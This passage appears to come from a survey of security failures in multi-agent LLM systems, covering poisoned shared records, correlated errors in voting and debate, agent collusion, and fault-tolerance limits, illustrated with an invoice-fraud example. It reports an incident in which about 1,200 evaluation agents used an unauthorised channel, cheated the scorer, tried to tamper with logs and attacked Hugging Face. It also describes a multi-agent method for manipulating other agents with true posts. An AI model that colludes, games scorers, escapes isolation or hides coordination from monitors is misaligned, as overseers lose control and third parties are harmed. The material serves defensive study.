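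The monitor did worst on medical questions, where it flagged a planting task in only 3.0% of runs. The false correction was in its input, but it probably lacked the knowledge to recognise it as false. It did better where the correction contradicted a calculation in the discussion. Ahn and Chang ran it only on attacked discussions, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Its warnings also came after the record had been poisoned, so the record would remain available unless someone acted on them before the next task.

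Results for different defences are hard to compare because researchers measure success differently. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which proposes a method for managing trust between agents, counts an AiTM attack as successful when the system refuses a request. For three other attacks, its measure is the share of tasks the system gets wrong. On that measure, a team of agents that fails 20% of its tasks without any attack would already have a 20% "attack success rate".

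A log of every message doesn't show which one caused the harm. Yang and colleagues found 20 evaluations that recorded full traces of the agents' actions, but only one reported an explicit graph of how the events depended on one another. They recommend replaying the run without the suspected step to see whether the failure disappears. In the invoice system, an investigator could remove the reader's note and rerun the payment in a test environment. If the payer still chose the fraudster's account, the account number must have reached the payer by another route, and deleting the note would not stop the next payment to that account.

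## When agents confirm one another's errors

The term "collusive failure" covers both correlated error, in which nobody intends to mislead, and deliberate collusion. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases several agents approve something they should have rejected, but they need different remedies. For example, searching the agents' messages for secret signals won't help if they all misread the same smudged figure.

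Many systems rely on one agent to check another, but that check is much less useful if both agents tend to be wrong about the same things.

### The ChatDev case

Raza and colleagues illustrate collusive failure with an example from ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. In their account, a planner, a coder and a tester were working on a program together when an error in a shared planning module led to a faulty design. The coder implemented the design, and the tester approved the result. Each agent's approval seemed to confirm the others', and nothing outside the group contradicted them.

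Raza and colleagues cite two sources for the incident. The first is *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the system, but its main text doesn't report the incident. The roles it names are chief executive, technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester, with no planner. The testing phase also includes outside feedback, because the tester receives error messages from running the code. The second source, Lee and Tiwari's work on self-spreading injections, concerns deliberate attacks. The ChatDev case is therefore better treated as an illustration than as a documented incident.

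ChatDev plausibly illustrates how agents can confirm one another's errors. In each subtask, two agents talk until they agree on a solution. The exchange ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds, so agreement ends the check whether or not the code is right. ChatDev then passes only the agreed solution to the next phase. This keeps old conversation from overloading the agents, but it also removes any doubts they raised. Running the code would reveal a missing component, but a program built to a faulty design may run without errors.

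### Why shared mistakes defeat a vote

Suppose the company in the invoice example replaces its one checker with five. Each decides whether an invoice is valid, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them happen to be wrong about the same invoice:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

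If five checkers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 5.8%. When the errors all have the same cause, the checkers are right or wrong together and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, so paying for four extra checkers does not reduce the error rate.

Most real groups probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose 10% of invoices have a feature that misleads all five checkers, such as a badly scanned figure. On the other 90%, each checker is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others. Each is still wrong 20% of the time overall:

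$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$$

On the ordinary invoices, a majority of five is wrong only about 1.15% of the time, so the total error rate is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0115 \approx 0.110$$

Adding more checkers barely helps after that, because no number of them can vote away the 10% of invoices that mislead everyone:

| Number of checkers | Independent errors | Half of each checker's errors shared | All errors shared |
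|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |

A unanimous verdict also becomes less reliable. Five checkers who all agree are wrong about one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but about one time in six in the intermediate case. Yang and colleagues describe this as agreement that overstates the evidence.

Checkers can make the same error for several reasons. They may run on the same model and have the same blind spots. They may share a prompt that, for example, tells them to treat small discrepancies as rounding. They may rely on the same source, such as the reader's extract, in which case five different models would all approve the same misread amount. Or they may see another answer before giving their own and go along with it.

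### How often different models make the same mistake

The obvious way to get independent errors is to use models from different companies. To test how different such models are, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one hosted by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions).

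On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Some similarities were easy to explain, as when one Llama model was based on another. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had also found that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated.

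Models with the same developer or the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with a 5.5-point rise in agreement, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. A company that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

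These figures can't be used directly in the voting calculation, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since models that otherwise have little in common could choose the same plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, because accurate models will agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

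Their hiring simulation comes closer to measuring the practical effect. Up to 20 firms used language models to rank real résumés, and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). If they all used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, around 20% got none. Using a variety of models helped a great deal, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, since every firm used the same job description.

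*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because two careful forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will make the same error whatever happens. The paper also acknowledges that some answers may have been in the training data.

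### What discussion does to errors

Agents that start with different answers may still converge on a wrong one. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined failures in seven frameworks for building groups of agents, with the help of six expert annotators. Its conference version describes a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces, or records of what the agents did, and a taxonomy built from 150 traces. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the taxonomy as 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. The ChatDev case would belong in the last group. ChatDev was among the frameworks studied, so these traces are better evidence of weak checking in such systems than the anecdote is.

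*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The team ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. The agents used open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

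The next table shows how the majority's answer changed between the start and end of a debate. The last two columns cover debates in which agents with the right answer began in the minority and either changed the group's answer or failed to. All figures are percentages of debates.

| Subject (test) | Wrong majority became right | Right majority became wrong | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority lost |
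|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 12.83 | 2.00 | 6.17 | 16.33 |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 24.92 | 4.83 | 9.92 | 12.33 |
| Linked facts (MuSiQue) | 16.25 | 1.75 | 6.42 | 15.17 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 13.21 | 1.42 | 7.00 | 9.17 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 56.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Ethical judgement (Ethics) | 3.25 | 12.25 | 1.88 | 28.75 |
| Overall | 20.73 | 3.62 | 5.78 | 13.50 |

Discussion helped more often than it hurt. The majority was right in 38.7% of debates at the start and 55.8% at the end. Medicine accounts for much of the gain, but majority accuracy also rose in every other subject except ethics, where it fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. Perhaps agents arguing about ethics have no document or calculation that could settle the question, so the more popular view tends to win.

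Correct minorities lost more than twice as often as they prevailed, but a simple vote at the start would also have defeated them, so these losses don't prove that discussion was the cause. The share of debates in which an initially correct majority ended up wrong is clearer evidence of conformity. Pitre and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, who found that debate can lower accuracy when agents abandon correct answers after reading their peers' responses.

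The timing of the errors supports the same explanation. Individual mistakes in reasoning or in understanding the question were most common in the first round. In the second round, after the agents had read one another's answers, reasoning errors fell and errors in reaching agreement rose. Groups that agreed too early ignored a later correction in 16.5% of cases, about 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. The agents also grew more confident over the rounds, even when they were wrong, so their stated confidence is a poor guide to when to stop a debate.

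Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both sets, but premature agreement appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and persistent misunderstanding of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. They conclude that successful groups differ mainly in recovering from mistakes. The comparison exaggerates this difference, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. It still suggests that preventing every first-round mistake is less important than giving the group some way to notice one.

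A single faulty agent doesn't always mislead the others. In Ahn and Chang's study, teams of agents usually resisted a false correction that a malicious member merely stated, but the same correction tended to mislead them more often when it appeared in their shared records. Something similar may happen without an attacker, if an honest mistake in a shared file influences agents that would have questioned it in a message from another agent.

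### Making the checks more independent

Adding agents is the easiest change to make, but Pitre and colleagues found that increasing the number from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups suppressed more correct minority answers. The voting calculation predicts roughly this result for agents that share many of their errors.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer and an architecture added about 14 points to the rate at which two models agreed on a wrong answer. Choosing models that share neither should remove that increase, but the models would still agree on wrong answers well above chance. In the debates that failed, teams running on one model had more trouble correcting mistakes, while mixed teams had more trouble communicating.

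Variety can also make a group worse if the additional models are weak. Suppose a company has one checker that is wrong 5% of the time and adds two that are each wrong 30% of the time. Even if all their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is wrong 11.1% of the time, so the company would have done better using only the first checker.

A cheaper alternative is to give the same model different roles. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. They found that an agent told to be a careful reviewer was more likely to find bugs than one without a role, which gave vaguer feedback. In the debates, however, roles had no detectable effect. A role may help when it tells an agent what to look for, which is easier in a code review than in a discussion where every agent answers the same question.

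If each agent commits to an answer before reading the others', the program has a record of any disagreement and can require the group to resolve it. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving dissent in this way, but they didn't test a debate that enforces it. Their figures suggest that stopping at the first answers would be a mistake, since discussion improved the majority vote in five of the six subjects, though the initial vote was better for ethical questions.

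Agents' first answers are independent only if nothing has influenced all the agents beforehand. Ahn and Chang's agents leaned towards the wrong answer before the discussion began if they had read a poisoned record, so collecting their answers separately would not have removed that error.

A program could also try to predict premature agreement. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to do this from patterns such as disagreement, changes of answer and stated confidence, without using the text of the messages. It classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a system that never gave a warning. For detecting agents that had failed to find any answer and would not recover, the figures were 89% and 69%. Pitre and colleagues claim very high recall in their introduction, but the trained model predicted only 69% to 74% of the errors. Simple rules caught up to 98%, but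 did so by flagging nearly every debate. The experiment didn't measure whether acting on a warning would have improved the final answer.

An external test can reveal an error even when all the agents have agreed that the work is correct. In ChatDev, 81% of programs ran when the process stopped after code review, in which one agent reads another's code. Adding a testing phase, in which the agents run the program and see its errors, raised this to 88%. The most common error found in testing was a missing module, which a reader can easily overlook but running the program exposes.

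The test improved only what it measured. A score for how closely the program matched the user's description barely changed, from 0.798 to 0.802. The score is crude, because it compares embeddings of the description and the code, but the small change is consistent with the test's design. If the planner had misunderstood what the user wanted, the faulty program could still have run and passed. To catch that mistake, someone would have to write tests from the original request, not from the agents' design.

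The largest measured improvement came from giving agents access to retrieved documents, which reduced the failure rate in Pitre and colleagues' debates from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two tests that require linking several facts. The experiment didn't test whether each agent needs a different source. If they all retrieve the same false document, retrieval becomes another shared cause of error.

An agent without independent evidence can only check another agent's answer against its own. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this by having models grade other models without an answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right whenever they would have given the same ones. This effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. The graders also understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked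 right answers as wrong on questions they had themselves got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each grader against known correct answers.

In the invoice system, the purchase order gives the checker separate evidence of the amount. If the reader misreads €1,200 as €12,000, its extract won't match the purchase order. The checker has no such evidence for the bank account, because it sees the account number only in the reader's extract and in the notes file, which the reader can also write to. A second checker from another vendor would approve the same wrong account number if it read the same two documents. Giving the existing checker access to the company's supplier register would help more, provided that nobody fills in the register from the reader's notes.

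## When agents coordinate against their instructions

Collusion, unlike correlated error, requires at least two agents to coordinate and produce a result that conflicts with their instructions. A single hijacked payer that sends money to a fraudster isn't colluding, because no other agent is involved. If the reader and the checker agree privately on which of them handles the longest invoices, they are coordinating, but the result probably doesn't conflict with their instructions.

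Collusion can start when an attacker controls several agents, when the goals people assign give agents a reason to coordinate, or when agents begin to coordinate while working on a task. Chu lists collusion among the severely under-studied threats.

### Agents controlled by an attacker

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which several agents controlled by an attacker lead other agents to a false belief through posts that are each true. In the invoice system, a fraudster might send three emails from different addresses. One mentions that a supplier has moved its head office, another that the supplier's old bank is closing branches, and the last gives the number of a newly opened business account. If each statement is true, a filter that looks for false statements won't catch the emails, even though together they suggest that the supplier has changed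 banks.

The attacker chooses an ordered sequence $S$ from a pool of true fragments so that

$$P(H_f \mid S) > P(H_r \mid S)$$

where $H_f$ is the false explanation, $H_r$ is the real one, and $P$ is the strength of the victim's belief after reading the sequence.

Three agents prepare the posts. A Writer drafts an account from true material that favours the false conclusion. An Editor cuts the draft into posts and arranges them so that a reader will infer a connection. A Director plays the part of the victim, rejects untrue statements and sends back drafts that aren't persuasive enough. The posts never state the conclusion. Fake accounts then publish them as if they came from unrelated people.

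The team tested the attack on rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events. Five copies of a victim model read the posts for each rumour, and the attack succeeded whenever a copy accepted the rumour. The average success rate was 74.4% for eight proprietary models and 70.6% for six open ones. Among Anthropic's small Haiku models, the rate fell from 91.5% for Claude 3 to 76.7% for Claude 3.5 and 42.4% for Claude 4.5, so the averages may overstate the risk for newer models.

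On one event, the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the researchers also removed parts of the attacking team:

| Attacking team | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Writer, Editor and Director | 77.0% |
| Without the Editor | 69.7% |
| Without the Director's revisions | 63.5% |
| One agent with one prompt | 26.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective manipulation comes from specialised agents working together. But the single agent in their comparison had only one attempt, while the team could revise its work. Giving the single agent the same number of revisions would show more clearly how much the division of labour contributes.

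A follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), examined how the victims went wrong. In posts about the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and the victim concluded that there were 13 hostages. Checking by other agents didn't help much. A majority vote of five victims still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that could read both the original posts and the victims' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

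*Lying with Truths* calls the victims "implicit colluders", which is a loose use of the term because only the attacker's own agents are colluding. The victims don't coordinate, and they report their actual conclusions. Their errors are correlated because the attacker induced them.

The rates also need to be interpreted with some care. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false. In at least one example, the attacker's draft said that reports had mentioned what the rumour claimed, which is more than a hint. Ordinary coverage may also have been persuasive. In a separate test on six open models, a randomly chosen set of attack posts produced stronger belief in a rumour than a randomly chosen set of ordinary reports only about 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

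The follow-up also tested a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the claim, and warns the agent if none does. The monitor made four models' decisions more accurate, by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. However, 61.2% of the comparison feeds, which promoted claims that were not rumours, also lacked such a post, so the monitor could cast doubt on many legitimate claims.

### Incentives that make coordination pay

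Agents can also have a reason to coordinate when no attacker is involved. Suppose two competing companies each use an agent to set prices and tell it to maximise profit. The table gives invented figures for one company's monthly profit, in thousands of euros, for each combination of prices.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent charges the high price | 10 | 2 |
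| Own agent charges the low price | 18 | 6 |

In a single month, the low price is always the better choice, so both companies end up with 6. If the agents meet every month, each can answer a price cut by charging the low price from then on. Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \geq 18 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

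which holds when $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. The agents could then keep prices high for years without exchanging a message.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithmic collusion in markets as algorithms coordinating prices without human intervention, which makes competition law harder to enforce. Each pricing agent may be doing exactly what its own company asked, but the coordination conflicts with customers' interests and with the rules the companies have to follow.

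Research on collusion between programs predates LLM agents. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which simple learning programs sustained collusion over repeated rounds, and later studies in which LLM agents developed collusive strategies on their own. Economists have studied LLM agents that set prices, trade in auctions and compete over several goods. With several goods, competitors can also collude through market division, in which each takes some goods and leaves the rest to its rivals.

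A pricing experiment needs to compare the agents' profit with what competition would produce. If $\pi$ is the average profit in the experiment, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the profit under full collusion, a common scale is

$$\frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

In the example, an average profit of 9 would give (9 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 0.75. A high score isn't proof of collusion, because agents that never considered cutting their prices would get one too. An experimenter can check by forcing one agent to charge the low price for a month. If its rival retaliates and both later return to the high price, the agents are probably responding to each other. The experimenter can also compare the results with those of a single-round game, where agents can't retaliate later.

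### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, and were supposed to work separately. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices.

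In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a channel that nobody had authorised. They developed a general way of cheating on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent several days working together on ways to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's account of the findings, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their apparent motive was to find out how the scorer worked. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands, which doesn't match the investigators' figure.)

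Nakamura and colleagues cite the incident as an example of agents that may collude over a message board to pursue a goal other than the one they were given. The incident meets the basic conditions for collusion. Many agents communicated and divided up work, and their joint work broke the isolation they were supposed to work under and harmed another company. Similar reasoning alone can't explain this, since agents that merely thought alike would not have needed to exchange files.

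The case is less clear for individual agents. Some of the 700 may have followed instructions they found on the board without understanding the plan, which would be closer to a spreading injection. At least one understood enough to refuse. A version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious and decided not to participate. An agent inside the group could therefore recognise the attack, though this doesn't show how many others did.

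The agents' assigned goal also contributed to the coordination. OpenAI presumably wanted them to solve the evaluation honestly, but a scorer rewards whatever it accepts, so a method of fooling it was useful to every agent. "Collusion" is a fair name for what they did, as long as it doesn't imply that all the agents had a secret pact from the start, because the coordination arose during the task.

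The evidence about the agents' intentions is limited. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's transcript isn't proof of what it did. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, but a commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for very restrictive terms of access. METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions they should answer, including whether different instances of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

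### Measuring talk and action separately

The Hugging Face investigators had to reconstruct what happened afterwards. *Colosseum* instead gives agents a cooperative task with a known score, then changes the conditions and measures the difference. In one version, agents act for software engineers and share out work from a list. Each agent claims one task or skips. The team's score is

$$B_d \cdot \text{tasks} + B_p \cdot \text{priority} - \text{cost} - P_v \cdot \text{duplicates}$$

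The team earns more reward for claiming more tasks and more important ones, with weights $B_d$ and $B_p$. The cost is higher when an agent takes work it has little skill or time for, and $P_v$ is the penalty when two agents claim the same task.

Nakamura and colleagues measure actions through regret. An agent's regret $\delta_i$ is the extra credit it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

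$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the score, $x$ is the set of all agents' choices, and $x_{-i}$ is the choices of every agent except $i$. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If this advantage rises when two agents get a private channel, the pair may be gaining at the others' expense. Another language model reads the agents' messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

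Measuring both what agents say and what they do distinguishes cases that would look the same on one measure alone. Agents may plan to collude and carry out the plan, or plan it and then choose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They may also gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

In the baseline, all the agents talk on one public channel. The experiment then adds a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, but keeps the task and instructions the same and gives no hint that they should collude. In a further condition, the pair is also told to maximise its own joint reward. The table shows how many of 19 models changed relative to the baseline.

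| Condition | Coalition advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 | 2 |
| Private channel and instructions to favour the pair | 15 | 15 |

*Colosseum* claims in its abstract that most models show a propensity to collude when they have a secret channel. The result for actions is weaker. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a small rise by chance even if the channel had no effect. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect a reliable effect. The collusion rating did rise reliably, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71).

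Nakamura and colleagues reran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 random starting points instead of ten and found a significant increase in its coalition advantage. They chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first experiment, and they describe the result as exploratory.

Even the increase in suspicious talk may be partly innocent. In a sample message from a run without instructions to collude, one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicates, which is good teamwork. Human annotators and the rating model agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67 over 36 transcripts), but less well on questions about tampering and manipulation (0.37 and 0.42). The private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of extra talk and secrecy.

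Instructions to collude had a clearer effect, which depended on the colluders' roles. In a hospital simulation, one agent controlled supplies that every department needed. When a coalition that included this agent was instructed to sabotage the hospital at the coalition's own expense, the hospital's normalised regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. When the same coalition tried only to benefit itself, its members usually gained an advantage, but regret stayed in the normal range of 0.04 to 0.09, so checking only the hospital's overall performance would have missed the collusion.

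The agents weren't always good at colluding. In some tests of persuasion, the coalition's regret more than doubled because its members all pursued the same attractive task and got in each other's way. With the model Kimi K2, a plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward worked better than instructions that encouraged deception. More capable models might coordinate better, so failed collusion is weak evidence that later versions of the same system will be safe.

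### Collusion or similar reasoning

Two agents that run on the same model may approve the same fraudulent invoice without any contact. Repeated trials can help to distinguish this from coordination. If two agents receive the same input $x$ and can't influence each other, their random choices should be independent once the input is fixed:

$$P(a_1, a_2 \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \, P(a_2 \mid x)$$

Suppose each of two checkers approves a doubtful invoice half the time. Without a link between them, both should approve it in about 25% of trials, even if they are identical copies. If both approve it in 45% of trials, something links their decisions, perhaps a message, or a note that one wrote and the other read.

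The test can miss coordination. If each checker approves the invoice every time, the result is the same with or without a link between them. The test can also miss the pricing agents in the earlier example, which can coordinate by watching each other's past prices, because those prices are part of the input. Finding a link doesn't show that the agents acted against their instructions, so a tester still needs a measure of harm such as regret.

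Cutting the agents off from each other shows whether a harmful result depends on communication. But if the suspicious approvals stop, one agent may only have been passing on an honest mistake. To test for collusion itself, a tester could follow Yang and colleagues' advice to keep the agents connected and either remove one agent's incentive to cooperate or replace one agent with a different model. *Colosseum* is limited because it assumes that the auditor already knows which agents form the coalition, and it infers collusion from behaviour without establishing intent.

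### Limiting what a coalition can do

Separation of duties splits the powers needed to complete a sensitive action between agents. In the invoice system, the checker can approve an invoice but can't send money, so a dishonest checker has to enlist or deceive the payer. This protects the company much less if the two agents share a model and a notes file.

The hospital experiment supports giving each agent narrow powers. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less effective than those that included the supply agent, because they had fewer harmful actions available. With GPT models, deliberate sabotage by departments still raised the hospital's regret to between 0.13 and 0.20. A designer could divide control of the supplies between two agents or have a person approve unusual transfers.

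Restricting channels makes coordination harder. The company could remove private messages and let agents exchange only fixed fields such as an amount and an approval. But a forbidden channel may still exist, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads everything on a permitted channel may still miss their coordination.

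When a private channel has a legitimate use, an operator can audit it. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private messages of agents instructed to collude. Whenever the agents coordinated, the monitor reported it on the public channel. In 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor flagged every private agreement about who would do which task, whether or not it harmed anyone. That rule is easy to apply in an experiment, but in a company it would produce many alarms about harmless planning.

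Checking claims against a reliable record can help even if the colluders keep talking. In a meeting-scheduling task, colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away all week. Agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. When they could also see a fixed record of the colleague's real availability, they believed it in none of the 40 cases.

Collusion is a reason to monitor the whole group, because each agent's part may look harmless on its own. In the Hugging Face case, a reader of a single transcript could have missed how many agents were working together. The attempts to tamper with logs are also a reason to store records where the agents can't change them. One agent refused to join, which suggests that agents could warn of collusion if operators gave them a simple way to report it to a person.

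### Voting when some participants are faulty

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can reach agreement when some of its members fail or lie. A classical result is that fewer than a third may be faulty. Let $n$ be the number of participants and $f$ the number that are faulty. The faulty ones may stay silent, so the group has to be able to decide after hearing from $n-f$ members. Any two sets of $n-f$ members have at least $n-2f$ members in common. If all of those were faulty, they could tell one set to pay an invoice and the other to reject it, and honest members could reach opposite decisions. At least one shared member must therefore be honest:

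$$n - 2f > f \quad \Longrightarrow \quad n > 3f$$

A group of agents needs at least four members to tolerate one faulty member if they have to agree by exchanging messages that may arrive late. If a trusted program instead collects and counts one vote from each agent, an honest majority is enough.

The guarantee is only that the agents agree, so their decision can still be wrong. In *Lying with Truths*, the majority accepted most of the rumours even though the attacker controlled none of the five voters. Counting only attacker-controlled voters gives $f=0$, but if $f$ also includes honest agents misled by the posts, the group was often far beyond the limit.

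Copied models make such sudden failures more likely. Suppose ten agents vote, and a hostile document misleads each of them with probability 5%. The group can tolerate three faulty members. If the failures are independent, the chance that four or more agents fail is about 0.1%. If the agents are copies that all react to the document in the same way, either all ten fail or none do, and the chance that all ten fail is 5%.

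Freely created agents cause a different problem, because the limit depends on who counts as a participant. If there are $h$ honest agents and an attacker adds $f$ more, the group stays within the limit only while

$$f < \frac{h+f}{3} \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad f < \frac{h}{2}$$

If a system has ten honest agents, an attacker who can add five new ones controls a third of the total and reaches the limit without corrupting any of the original ten. Yang and colleagues warn that claims based on the share of malicious agents are incomplete unless the system specifies how it admits agents, establishes their identity and treats agents created by other agents. One remedy is to give each accountable person or company a single vote, however many agents it runs. Another is to count an agent and all its copies as one participant.

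Neither rule helps if most of the original members join the harmful effort. About 58% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident took part in the attack, so a vote among them might well have approved it.

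## Where the taxonomies overlap and what they leave out

A single fraud can combine outside text, stored memory and a failed check between agents. The taxonomies describe such a case in very different ways.

### One fraud under five taxonomies

In May, a fraudster emails the company in the invoice example a letter in the name of a real supplier. The letter gives a new bank account number and contains no instruction to the software. The fraud then has four steps:

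1. The reader opens the letter as part of its normal work.
2. The reader saves the account number in the shared notes, because it has a general rule to save useful supplier details.
3. In June, the real supplier sends an invoice that doesn't print an account number. The reader copies the number from the notes into its extract. The checker compares the extract with the same notes, finds a match and approves the invoice.
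4. The payer sends the money to the fraudster.

The June invoice is genuine and its amount matches the purchase order, so the checker has no other reason to object. None of the five works in the table discusses this case. The labels come from applying their definitions to it.

| Taxonomy | 1. Letter arrives | 2. Reader saves the number | 3. Checker approves from the notes | 4. Payer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
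| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (OWASP list for agents) | None | Memory and context poisoning | Cascading failures | Tool misuse |
| Baek and colleagues | Environmental manipulation | Memory and knowledge poisoning | Shared-state manipulation; threat propagation | Unauthorised action |
| Yang and colleagues | Outsider; admission | State propagation | State propagation; collective commitment; loss of independence | Authority transfer and action; authorisation failure |
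| Dash and colleagues | Weak-signal payload | Policy-conformant fact injection | Retrieval of the false entry, but no label for the failed check | Effect in a later session |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No separate label | Memory and RAG poisoning, for the whole attack | No separate label | No separate label |

Four of the five taxonomies classify the second step as memory poisoning, with Dash and colleagues naming a specific kind, while Yang and colleagues call it state propagation. The taxonomies differ most on the third step. The checker worked as designed, but its approval added no information because the extract and the notes had the same origin. Only Yang and colleagues label this problem, calling it loss of independence. "Cascading failures" and "threat propagation" describe how the false number spread, which is a different problem from the check being unable to reject it.

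The OWASP list has no category for the letter itself, as its goal hijack category covers hidden prompts. The labels for the payment also fit loosely, because the payer was allowed to pay suppliers. Baek and colleagues, however, recognise that individually permitted steps can add up to an unauthorised result.

This fraud fits three OWASP entries and five of Baek and colleagues' threat families, but Truong-Le and colleagues would count it once because they assign each attack to a single class according to its decisive mechanism. Their multi-agent class includes only attacks in which interaction between agents is central, and someone who thought the empty check was decisive could argue that this fraud belongs there. Any ranking of the "most common" attacks therefore depends partly on how attacks are counted.

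Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders apply written rules separately. The coders disagreed more about what counted as one attack than about how to classify it. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but they had only 164 in common. They gave the same class to 78.62% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified. The team later settled the differences by going back to the sources.

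### Whether the attacker's text has to be present

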